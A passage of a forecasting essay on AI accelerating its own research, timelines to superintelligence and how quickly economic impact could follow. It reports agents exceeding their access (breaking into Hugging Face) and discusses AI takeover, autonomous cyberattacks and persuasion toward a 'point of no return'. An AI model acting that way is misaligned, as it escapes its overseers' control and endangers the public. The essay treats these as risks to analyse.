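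Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating research. In September the company said it had seen no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. By early November it said in share-sale documents that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's September estimate, from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, at a speedup of at least 1.5x, which is compatible with METR's 1.9x. With a 2x threshold and measurements this uncertain, a small change in the data could explain the apparent reversal.

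### How fast Anthropic's researchers would have to be working

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than 2x, as Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report.

Her argument begins with effective compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better software has to supply all the extra progress. Thomas Kwa's growth rates, 5x a year for software and 2.6x for compute, make the size of the effect clear. On a logarithmic scale, software then accounts for about 63% of ordinary progress and compute for 37%. To double the total, software has to improve

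*(2 − 0.37) / 0.63 ≈ 2.6 times as fast*

This agrees with Cotra's own figure of 2.5 to 3, though she uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, research effort grows only with the square root of labour, so a 2x to 3x software speedup requires 4x to 9x the labour. After months of faster progress, the easy improvements are gone and keeping up the pace takes more work. Cotra therefore suggests that an uplift of about 10x may be necessary by now. She compares this to researchers having ten days for every day that passes outside. Giving each of them a team of ten would achieve much less, because ten people get in each other's way.

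The answer depends heavily on how much labour contributes to software progress. In the middle of Kwa's parameter ranges, the exponent on labour is about 0.21 instead of a half. Labour would then have to increase about 95-fold to make software improve 2.6 times as fast, and nobody at Anthropic claims an increase close to that. Either labour contributes much more to AI research than Kwa assumed, or AI labour explains less of the speedup than METR believes.

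Anthropic's staff report an uplift close to Cotra's. In informal polls and interviews, people using the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures deserve considerable doubt. After Anthropic published its 4x survey result in April, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and said that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk.

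Respondents to a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI increased the value of their work by 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026. METR staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, probably because they remembered studies in which people had overestimated their gains.

Merged code offers a check that doesn't depend on anyone's impression. Anthropic reported that each contributor was merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July note for METR (2026), Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding, and used a standard economic formula in which

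*uplift = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8*

M is the increase in code, and β is the share of time that used to be spent on coding. If AI speeds up the writing of unimportant code more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x. It would be lower still if AI wrote longer code for the same purpose, or code that is barely useful.

The staff polls for Mythos 5, from about the same time, implied 6x. Kwa was estimating only the effect of coding agents, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. But if October's 12x is too high by the same proportion, the true uplift is about 5x. That is within Cotra's initial range of 4x to 9x and about half of what she thinks the current pace requires. It would still be a very large effect that few outside researchers expected in 2026.

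### The November forecasts

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. This fits METR's numbers, since attributing 80% of the 0.9 increase over the historical pace to AI gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7. This estimate puts the world five months ahead of the group's *AI 2027* scenario.

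In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7x speedup by November. The group therefore kept its existing model but discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's figure. In the remaining simulations, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. If the simulations must also match a speedup of only 1.2x in May, the date moves later because growth in them is slower.

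This filtering assumes that the model was sound and the world simply followed one of its unlikely paths. The model may instead be wrong in a way that also affects what happens next, and Lifland and colleagues could not establish why it had missed. They also used several simpler methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match a 1.7x speedup | February 2027 |
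| Recent growth in research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Gain in uplift per point on the capabilities index keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels continue to rise | late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of software feedback | some time in 2027 |
| Staff-reported uplift grows exponentially | mid-2028 |

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods extrapolate from a few months of data, much of it from one company, and several depend on METR's estimate or on staff surveys. Davidson's model gives 2027 only if it assumes that software alone can sustain accelerating progress. But most of the simple methods leave out any further speedup from automation, so their dates could be too late.

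An extrapolation of AI progress can depend heavily on which level of automation it measures. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of research work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and a curve drawn through those numbers soon approaches 100%. But a Superhuman AI Researcher needs something like AL5, and Claude had not reached that level in any area that Anthropic measured, so there is no AL5 trend to extrapolate.

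Based on this evidence, the whole group now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Lifland's median had been around 2030. In the November post, the milestone is roughly the point where a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is slightly easier than making human researchers unnecessary, since people might still add something to a team of AIs.

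Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Such AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would undermine the main conclusions.

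METR's evidence is compatible with much smaller revisions. At the bottom of its range, progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, and if 80% of the increase is due to AI, the AI-driven speedup is 1.24x. According to Mowshowitz, the Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup between 1.15x and 1.3x this year. A forecaster who had agreed with Greenblatt and thinks METR's estimate is somewhat high would therefore have little reason to change their predicted date.

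Cotra goes further than the AI Futures Project by saying that, if faster progress produces better AI, which speeds up progress again, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, or by about November 2027. She attaches no probability to this. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz's review of the November forecasts. However, a takeover is a different event from superintelligence, and "possible" could mean almost any probability. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

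Mowshowitz thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is less than 50% likely, "but not so far under 50%". He would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slows development and nothing close to one exists by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report, partly because they had ignored what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress. He questions whether a few points on one chart should move anyone's forecast so much. A forecast that moves by years because of a single report was probably badly calibrated before and may be no better now.

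### Evidence for a later date

The most direct challenge to these forecasts comes from data on how AI companies use their own systems. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tasks with clear instructions and a mechanical test of success, while real research is messier. Figures from OpenAI and Google show that the tasks AI can handle in their actual work are much shorter than the benchmarks suggest. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that AI could do at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's time horizon predicts.

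This is close to what an automated researcher would need, because a system that works without people has to be reliable over long, poorly defined projects. But four months is a short period, and employees choose which tasks to give to AI. When a better model arrives, they may try harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. Naam also uses hardly any data from Anthropic, because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

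Naam and METR could both be right. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and people still direct the research. AI could double the pace at which a company improves its benchmark scores while itself improving much more slowly at the judgement that people supply. Mathematics is an extreme example of a field where checkable answers help AI. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* in late November that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic had then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

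In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add evidence from models the public can use. They conclude that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly but becoming harder to measure. This difficulty in measurement weakens any confident forecast.

The feedback loop may also be too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a self-sustaining loop would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%, and found a gain of about 9%. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that the gain per point has recently risen, but the staff polls don't clearly show this. If reported uplift doubled from 6x to 12x in four months, and the index was rising 1.9 times as fast as its usual 15 points a year, the index rose about 9.5 points while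 uplift doubled. That is a gain of 7% to 8% per point, about half the threshold. This calculation is very rough because it treats Anthropic's index as equivalent to Epoch AI's and takes "a few months" to mean four. If it is right, an automated researcher could still arrive in 2027 because AI companies are also adding compute. But progress would depend on continued growth in compute, and a takeoff driven by software alone would be unlikely.

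Broad panels expect AGI much later than the AI Futures Project does. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported on a panel of experts whose median forecast was an 80% chance that most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation in which AI remained mediocre would postpone the date, even if AI had already automated AI research. The panel answered in April and May, so it could not take METR's findings into account.

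On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, the median forecast in late July was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The second question requires robotic skill, including the assembly of a model car, so it could resolve years after AI can do all office work. These dates fall between those of the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, but the definitions differ too much to treat the Metaculus dates as a compromise.

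The table brings the forecasts together.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | by end of 2027 | over 50% | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | by end of 2027 | 35–65% | presumably the same |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | by end of 2027 | somewhat under 50% | none stated |
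| Cotra | superintelligence | by about November 2027 | none given | acceleration compounds |
| Christiano, reported by Mowshowitz | possible AI takeover | 6–12 months from November 2026 | none given | current pace continues |
| Metaculus | "weakly general AI" | by August 2028 | 50% | none |
| Metaculus | first general AI system, with robotic skill | by October 2032 | 50% | none |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, demanding definition | by 2047 | 50% | AGI arrives before 2100 |
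| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, demanding definition | by 2050 | 50% | AGI arrives before 2100 |

### From an automated researcher to superintelligence by June 2028

None of these numbers is a probability for superintelligence by June 2028, let alone for deeply powerful superintelligence. A Superhuman AI Researcher only has to excel at AI research. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to be better than the best people at virtually all cognitive work, including the work of lawyers, managers and physicists, which is often harder to check than AI research. Superintelligence has to be far better than the best people across that same range of work.

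Deeply powerful superintelligence would also have to design experiments so well that slow physical processes don't stop it from compressing decades of technological progress into about a year. An AI that is brilliant at AI research may not be able to do that. Each of these levels is harder to reach than the one before, so it can't be more likely than that one by any given date. How much less likely it is depends on how quickly each level leads to the next.

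The 35% to 65% for Top-Expert-Dominating AI is the best starting point, because it is the most advanced milestone for which the November forecasts give a number. Take the middle of the range, 50% by the end of 2027. Suppose that in 60% of those cases superintelligence follows by June 2028. That is twice Lifland's 30% for the whole passage from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, but the passage from Top-Expert-Dominating AI is shorter, and most of the research would already be automatic. Suppose also a 10% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in the first half of 2028, with superintelligence following by June in a fifth of those cases. The probability is then

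*0.50 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 32%*

The 32% estimate still assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. Companies paused some of their work for weeks in 2026, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. But President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, and a pause of a few weeks would change little. A 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay superintelligence past June 2028 seems reasonable, which lowers the estimate to 24%.

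The last step is to decide how much to trust the November forecasts at all. A forecaster might give them half the weight and the other half to the view that progress on messy work is slow, under which superintelligence by June 2028 has perhaps a 2% chance. The result is 0.5 × 24% + 0.5 × 2% = 13%. Changing the starting probability and the weight gives a range:

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
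| Top-Expert-Dominating AI by end of 2027, without a slowdown | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Superintelligence by June 2028, without a slowdown | 23% | 32% | 41% |
| After a 25% chance of a long slowdown | 17% | 24% | 31% |
| Weight given to the November forecasts | 15% | 50% | 100% |
| Superintelligence by June 2028 | 4% | 13% | 31% |

A defensible range is therefore about 4% to 30%. The range is lower for deeply powerful superintelligence, at about 2% to 15% if half of the systems that qualified as superintelligence by June 2028 had also reached that level.

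The low end is reasonable if METR's doubling is mostly confined to checkable tasks, or is due much more to other causes than METR thinks, and if Naam's data are the better guide to when AI could run a research programme by itself. Even then, the November forecasts deserve some weight because METR has access to internal evidence. Going much below 4% would require being almost certain that those forecasts are wrong, or that superintelligence would arrive more than a few months after AI that outperforms top experts.

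The high end assumes that METR's central estimate is right and the acceleration continues. It also uses the most confident figure from Lifland and colleagues and gives no weight to anyone who disagrees with them. To go much above 30%, a forecaster would have to expect an even faster move from expert-level AI to superintelligence, or be nearly sure that neither companies nor governments will impose a long slowdown before June 2028.

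## What superintelligence could speed up, and what would still take time

A superintelligence that arrived in June 2028 would have six months to transform the world before the two-year forecast period ended. The electric motor and the personal computer took decades to do so, but people did all the work of adopting them, and much of it was mental work such as designing products, planning new layouts and teaching staff. A superintelligence could do that mental work itself, so the historical lag is a good guide only to the delays that had other causes.

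In a fast takeoff, more of those delays would come after superintelligence exists, though the total wait from AGI to impact may well be shorter. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes slow forecasts in which compute shortages hold back AI while building times and regulation hold back automation, so AI and the economy change together over decades. If AI research takes off through software alone, superintelligence arrives in a world that still has roughly today's factories, power stations and laws.

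### AI that installs itself

The self-installing AI that Scott Alexander imagines would do nearly all the technical work of adoption, such as replacing an insurer's old claims system, so old software would no longer delay adoption for years. AI systems in 2026 can already do parts of this work. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI translated the 500,000 lines of code behind Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language in under two weeks.

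The insurer would still have to give permission. Amodei told Patel that jobs such as changing security settings take time even when the model can do them, because someone has to tell it to. A superintelligence wouldn't need to be told, but the directors, the lawyers and the regulator would each have to agree. The AI could draft all the documents in an afternoon and argue its case better than any salesman. That might cut a year of deliberation to a few weeks if the firm is willing, but it might make no difference if the firm isn't.

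Regulators can take much longer. Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that even the self-driving taxi company Waymo has faced a regulatory delay of only about five years. He means this as encouragement, since many economists expect decades, but five years is more than twice the two-year forecast window.

### AI-run firms, and who gives them power

Unwilling firms might not be able to hold out. If companies such as JPMorgan or Moderna don't want the "country of geniuses", Patel replied to Amodei, the geniuses will start their own companies. The economy could then change even if existing firms adopted nothing, because they would lose their customers to the new ones. (Patel himself thinks such geniuses are a long way off.)

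This would work fastest where customers can switch in minutes and no licence is needed, as with software, translation or design. A new insurer needs capital and a licence, and a new drug company needs trials, for which Patel allows a year. A firm that sells to other firms would also face the same purchasing delay as before, because the customer's lawyers have to approve any supplier, whoever runs it. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, said that Anthropic had launched a coding product rather than a pharmaceutical company because it had none of the resources a pharmaceutical company needs. Geniuses could raise the money for laboratories, but doing so and then equipping them would take much of a six-month window.

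Narayanan and Kapoor object to the idea that a sufficiently capable system will change the economy quickly. In *AGI is not a milestone*, from AI as Normal Technology, they distinguish a system's capability, which is its capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from its power, which is its ability to change the world. Power depends on what people connect the system to and allow it to do. Their example is Amodei's definition of powerful AI, which starts with abilities such as proving theorems and then adds permissions such as ordering materials and directing experiments. However capable an AI is, it can't do a medical researcher's whole job if society won't let it run large experiments on people. They expect the economic effects of AGI to take decades because they think businesses have strong reasons not to deploy AI without oversight, and that regulation can strengthen those reasons.

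The distinction is sound, and it means forecasts can't infer impact from capability alone. But it doesn't follow that people will withhold power for decades. An AI-run software company needs only one founder and willing suppliers, so preventing one would require every potential founder, cloud provider and bank to refuse. AI also sometimes gains access that nobody meant to give it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably call that a badly designed environment, which people can fix. They concede that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, and that it might bring some sudden impacts even if widespread diffusion took longer.

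Enough computing power to do half of all knowledge work might exist on the day superintelligence arrives. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a "country of geniuses" made up of millions of AI copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A million copies working around the clock would do the work of 42 million full-time employees at the lower speed, or 420 million at the higher one. If the world has about a billion knowledge workers, a few million copies could do half of their work without any new factories. But most of the world's employers would have to agree to use them, and six months is very little time for that.

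### The weak-link formula

Where some of the work can't go faster, the slow part increasingly sets the pace. If a share *s* of the work goes *k* times as fast and the rest goes at its old speed, the total speedup is

*1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)*

Suppose a company needs 100 weeks to develop a battery: 90 weeks of design, calculation and paperwork, and 10 weeks of charging and discharging test cells. If AI does the desk work 100 times faster, that work takes 0.9 weeks. The testing still takes 10, so the project takes 10.9 weeks and is about nine times as fast. Computer scientists use the name Amdahl's law for this limit, which is set by the part of the work that doesn't speed up.

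| Share of the work speeded up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | No limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 90% | 5.3x | 9.2x | 10x |
| 95% | 6.9x | 17x | 20x |
| 99% | 9.2x | 50x | 100x |

The difference between very good AI and superintelligence can therefore matter little. Making the battery company's desk work 1,000 times faster instead of 100 would save less than a week. Finding a way to test cells in five weeks would cut the project to 5.9 weeks, a 17x speedup, so a superintelligence would do best to work on shortening the tests. Amodei expects a similar pattern across science, where other factors limit what intelligence can do at first, but it finds ways around most of them over time.

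Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to the whole economy when they write that the weakest sector will limit long-term growth. But the formula allows for very large gains. If AI did 13% of the world's work at no cost, and the people it replaced were just as productive elsewhere, output would rise by 15%, even though the other 87% of the work went no faster. Binder (2026) makes a similar point about production in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

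Binder's reply works when progress is slow because there are too few people, but not when a step takes a fixed amount of time. Twenty times as many doctors could run twenty times as many drug trials side by side, but a two-year trial would still take two years. The number of trials matters more over twenty years, but for a forecast that ends in December 2028, the length of each trial matters more, and so does the time it takes 13% of the workforce to find other jobs.

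### Experiments, buildings and consent

Biology has some of the longest waits. Amodei says that growing cells takes days or weeks, animal experiments take months or more, and experiments on people often take years, with decades for some long-term outcomes. Experiments often have to run in sequence because each depends on the result of the last. Other fields may lack data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, so a superintelligence might help them mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. A superintelligence could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can now.

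Amodei still thinks AI could make the most important biological discoveries at least ten times as often. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, and often could have made them earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. This is good evidence that a shortage of ideas has held biology back. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree, and write that producing new findings isn't the bottleneck in science.

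Even if Amodei is right, a discovery has to become a treatment before it helps patients. He told Patel that distributing COVID vaccines took a year and a half, and that polio survives in remote places about fifty years after a vaccine became available. Patel answered that most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work. An AI that chose better drugs would avoid many of those failures, and trials of drugs with large effects need fewer patients. But a trial that checks whether patients are still healthy after two years has to follow them for two years. Amodei also expects AI to discover drugs faster than regulators can process them, and wants the approval system reformed.

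These waits matter most for deeply powerful superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe an "embodied bottleneck", in which an AI may think of new physical laws or biological mechanisms at digital speed but must confirm them at the speed of chemical reactions and moving machinery. Alexander adds that new technology usually comes from many people tinkering with the technology before it, so if each level of technology needs more than a year to spread, no intelligence can fit a century's worth of progress into one year. But he also notes that people invented more in 2025 than in the century after 4100 BC, so an enormous acceleration must be possible in principle. That comparison shows only that the pace can rise a great deal over 6,000 years.

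xAI built its first Colossus data centre exceptionally fast, which suggests that construction is usually slow partly for human reasons. A superintelligence could make such speeds common by planning deliveries and solving engineering problems. It still couldn't open a chip factory in six months unless the factory was already nearly finished. So until the end of 2028, it would have to run on chips and electricity that people had planned for before it existed.

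Laws and the need for consent can delay a technology long after it works. Amodei's examples are nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators, where he thinks regulation or misplaced fear greatly reduced the benefits. A superintelligence might persuade a government to change a law, but parliaments, courts and public consultations would still take time. He notes that these limits constrain an AI only if it respects them.

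### How fast robots and factories could multiply

To meet the 15% growth threshold for transformative impact, AI would probably have to expand physical production as well as office work. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimated the upper limit on how fast output could grow, using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumed that robots and AI could do all the work and that the economy reinvested everything it produced. With 2017 production methods and no new technology, output could double about once a year. If half the output went to consumers instead of being reinvested, doubling would take 20 months.

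Buildings and machines take time to build, but this slows growth only a little in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*. It reports a growth rate of 0.63 a year, or a doubling every 13 months, with a delay of six months for structures and about five weeks for equipment. Six months is very quick for a factory outside China, and a longer delay would slow growth further.

The rate describes an automated economy that already exists. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models how today's economy could create one, by investing part of its GDP in robot factories that then reinvest their own output. If *K* is the capital in those factories, *g* its growth rate, *i* the share of GDP invested and *Y* a constant GDP,

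*yearly growth in K = gK + iY*

The factories' net output is *gK*, which grows from zero to *i*(*e*^(*gt*) − 1) of GDP after *t* years. Suppose *g* were 0.65 and the world invested 5% of its GDP, several times what it now spends on AI data centres. The robot factories would then add about 2% to today's output after six months, 5% after a year, 13% after two years and 30% after three. World growth would pass 15% in the third year.

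Even that is too fast, because the equation leaves out the time it takes to turn money into working factories. In Binder's fuller simulation, electricity generation takes about four years to double, and the whole economy takes several years. In the short run, he expects investors to bid up the price of machinery, and factories may hire more people. The incentive to build would be huge, since by his figures a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour.

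*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reaches similar conclusions about the first year or two by looking at the robot industry. It estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, double the level of six months earlier, though mostly for research and marketing. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. American companies could convert a car plant in six to ten months. The current world supply of precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year.

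If demand for robots jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. In this scenario, manufacturers spend most of 2028 waiting for new factories. The United States faced a similar delay during the Second World War, when it needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. Drones are an exception. Ukraine's suppliers began in small workshops, and production passed 2 million a year.

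These estimates assume ordinary human managers. A superintelligence could design robots that need fewer reducers, find idle machinery and coordinate thousands of suppliers, and robots could later help build more robots. But even if the present ceiling of 500,000 humanoids all worked around the clock, they would supply only about as many hours as 2 million full-time workers, less than 0.1% of the world's workforce. During its first six months, a superintelligence would have to increase physical output mainly through existing people and machines.

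Regulation could slow all this, but Binder doubts it could stop it. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighboring state, and a country that refused them would fall behind the others. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, an interview with him, puts the doubling time at roughly a year even under heavy regulation. Competition of this kind takes years to change a country's policy, so the argument supports forecasts of large impacts in the 2030s much better than forecasts for 2028.

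### Amodei's estimates

Amodei expects much less growth than Binder, and much more than Narayanan and Kapoor. He told Patel that AI might bring economic growth of 10% to 20% a year. The 15% threshold is in the middle of that range, but he didn't say how soon growth would reach it. He also worries that growth could be 50% in Silicon Valley and places with social ties to it, while growth elsewhere stays close to its current rate. World output would then grow far more slowly than output in the most affected regions.

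He does give a timetable for revenue. In the slowest scenario he finds plausible, the "country of geniuses" arrives in 2028, when the AI industry's revenue has reached the low hundreds of billions of dollars, and revenue reaches the trillions in 2030. He suspects it will happen sooner. Robotics might take another year or two after the geniuses arrive.

Trillions in AI revenue could pay for very different amounts of work, depending on the price. If the world pays $50 trillion in wages, $2.5 trillion buys 5% of its labour at human prices. If AI did the work for a tenth of the price, the same revenue would pay for half of that labour. Amodei's slow case is therefore compatible with AI doing either very little knowledge work by 2030 or half of it.

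Amodei's estimates may be somewhat too slow for superintelligence, because a stronger system than the one he describes might win customers faster. His geniuses are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, which is closer to Top-Expert-Dominating AI than to superintelligence. The estimates could also be too fast, since Amodei sells AI and has reasons to expect customers to want it.

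The *AI 2027* scenario has a faster timetable. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives by early 2028 and automates most of the economy by about 2029. That lag of roughly one to two years requires governments in an arms race to push automation through despite public objections. Even in this scenario, most of the automation may come after December 2028.

### Impacts that need no customers

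All the delays so far slow harmful uses of AI much less than useful ones. A company has to persuade thousands of firms before its AI can do half of their work, while an attacker, or an AI acting on its own, doesn't need anyone's agreement. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei starts to worry about civilisation at the same level of AI that he thinks could bring the great benefits. The dangers could therefore begin as soon as that capability exists, while the benefits depend on adoption and would take longer.

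Cyberattacks probably have the shortest lag, because a program can reach its target over the internet within seconds. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that could give an ordinary user greater control of a machine. The AI also drafted the repairs, so the same skill helps defenders. But defence has an adoption lag, because the owners of millions of machines have to install the repairs, and some take months. If an attacker controlled a superintelligence, or its own goals led it to attack, it could stop payments or electricity within days or weeks of being developed.

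New weapons take longer. An AI could design one quickly, but testing and production need materials, equipment and time. A large arsenal would depend on the same factories as everything else, but a weapon that works in small quantities would not, so the lag might be months. Amodei told Patel that we might live in an "offense-dominant world", where one person or one AI could do damage that nobody else could prevent.

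Mass persuasion could use the phones and chatbots people already have, so it might affect an election within weeks. The American presidential election of November 2028 falls inside the two-year forecast window. It is very uncertain how much superhuman skill would help, since people may reject even a perfect argument if they distrust its source. Alexander uses "the point of no return" to mean the point after which people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He thinks persuasion is the easiest way for an AI to get there, because it could convince people not to try to stop it.

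Alexander gives a 25% chance that the point of no return comes within three years of AGI, and a 50% chance within ten. These match his figures for the diffusion gap, and he describes them as a rough attempt to combine his other estimates, so they are poor evidence that loss of control would come sooner than economic impact. He assumes that loss of control probably requires either widespread AI or a very powerful superintelligence that has spread somewhat.

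If loss of control comes earlier, it will most likely happen inside an AI company. Such a company gives its best model access to its code, chips and research long before customers can use the model, and Claude already leads some of Anthropic's AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction still applies, because the company can restrict what the model may do. But it has already given the model a good deal of power and has a strong commercial reason to give it more.

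These events might not meet either measure of transformative impact. A cyberattack that closed the banks would lower world output, and a government could lose control of an AI while most people still did their own office work. A forecaster who cares about such events has to estimate their probability separately, with a much shorter lag between capability and impact.

### What could follow within 6, 12 and 24 months

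The table shows what each view implies if a superintelligence has just appeared. Apart from the dates already given, the timings are extrapolations from the arguments of each view's supporters, and they assume no deliberate pause.

| View | Within 6 months | Within 12 months | Within 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability is not power (AI as Normal Technology) | better products; little change in how firms work | early users reorganise some tasks | useful gains, far below either measure |
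| Fast but limited adoption (Amodei) | rapid revenue growth; many new discoveries, few treatments | trillions in revenue if adoption is quick | trillions in revenue even if it is slow; better robots begin to spread |
| AI-run firms (Patel's argument, if the geniuses are real) | new competitors in software and online services | the first drugs finish short trials; established firms lose customers | AI could do half of knowledge work |
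| Industrial explosion (Binder) | higher prices for machinery; factories under construction | the first new robot factories open | robot production grows quickly from a small base; total output has not yet doubled |
| *AI 2027* scenario | governments force the pace of automation | AI does much of the economy's work | AI does most of it |

Serious cyberattacks and mass persuasion could occur within six months on every view except the first, where they would depend on how well people had restricted the system. A weapon that is dangerous in small quantities might follow within six to twelve months.

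For AI to do half of knowledge work within six months, employers, regulators and voters would have to consent to a larger change than they have ever accepted so quickly. This becomes much more plausible at twelve months and could be likely at 24 if AI-run firms can undercut all others. Growth of 15% in world output is harder to reach at every horizon, because even a superintelligence would need time to get factories built. In the simple model, even heavy investment in robots wouldn't produce that growth until the third year, unless AI found far more spare capacity in existing factories and offices than the published estimates assume.

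## Calculating the two-year forecast

The probability of transformative impact by December 2028 is a weighted average over different futures. A forecaster divides the possibilities into cases that don't overlap and leave nothing out, estimates the chance of impact in each case, and weights that chance by the probability of the case. This is the law of total probability. With a plateau, a continued trend and early superintelligence as the cases, it becomes

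*P(impact) = P(plateau) × P(impact | plateau) + P(trend) × P(impact | trend) + P(superintelligence) × P(impact | superintelligence)*

The vertical bar means "given", so P(impact | plateau) is the chance of impact if there is a plateau. "Superintelligence" here means that superintelligence exists by June 2028, month 18 of the 24.

Every possible future has to belong to exactly one case, or the probabilities won't add up to 100%. A takeoff that produces superintelligence only in October 2028 counts as a continued trend, because it leaves almost no time for impact. A year-long pause counts as a plateau, because firms would have roughly the same systems as before.

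### The time left after superintelligence arrives

The chance that a superintelligence transforms the economy within the two-year forecast period depends on when it arrives as well as on the lag between capability and impact. An arrival in June 2028 would leave six months for that transformation, compared with almost two years for an arrival in early 2027. The example below uses illustrative inputs.

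Assume that superintelligence, if it arrives by June 2028, is equally likely to arrive at any time from December 2026 onwards. Assume also that the lag follows an exponential distribution, the simplest choice for a waiting time. This means that impact has the same chance of happening each month if it hasn't happened yet. A median lag of 12 months corresponds to a chance of about 5.6% a month.

The table gives the chance of impact by December 2028 for three median lags. Twelve months is close to the faster published timetables for superintelligence, and 120 months is Scott Alexander's median for the spread of ordinary AGI.

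| Superintelligence arrives | Months left | 12-month lag | 36-month lag | 120-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 24 | 75% | 37% | 13% |
| June 2027 | 18 | 65% | 29% | 10% |
| December 2027 | 12 | 50% | 21% | 7% |
| June 2028 | 6 | 29% | 11% | 3% |
| Any of these months, equally likely | 6 to 24 | 56% | 25% | 8% |

The last row averages over all the arrival dates. For a median lag of *m* months, the average is

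*1 − (2^(−6/m) − 2^(−24/m)) / (0.693 × 18/m)*

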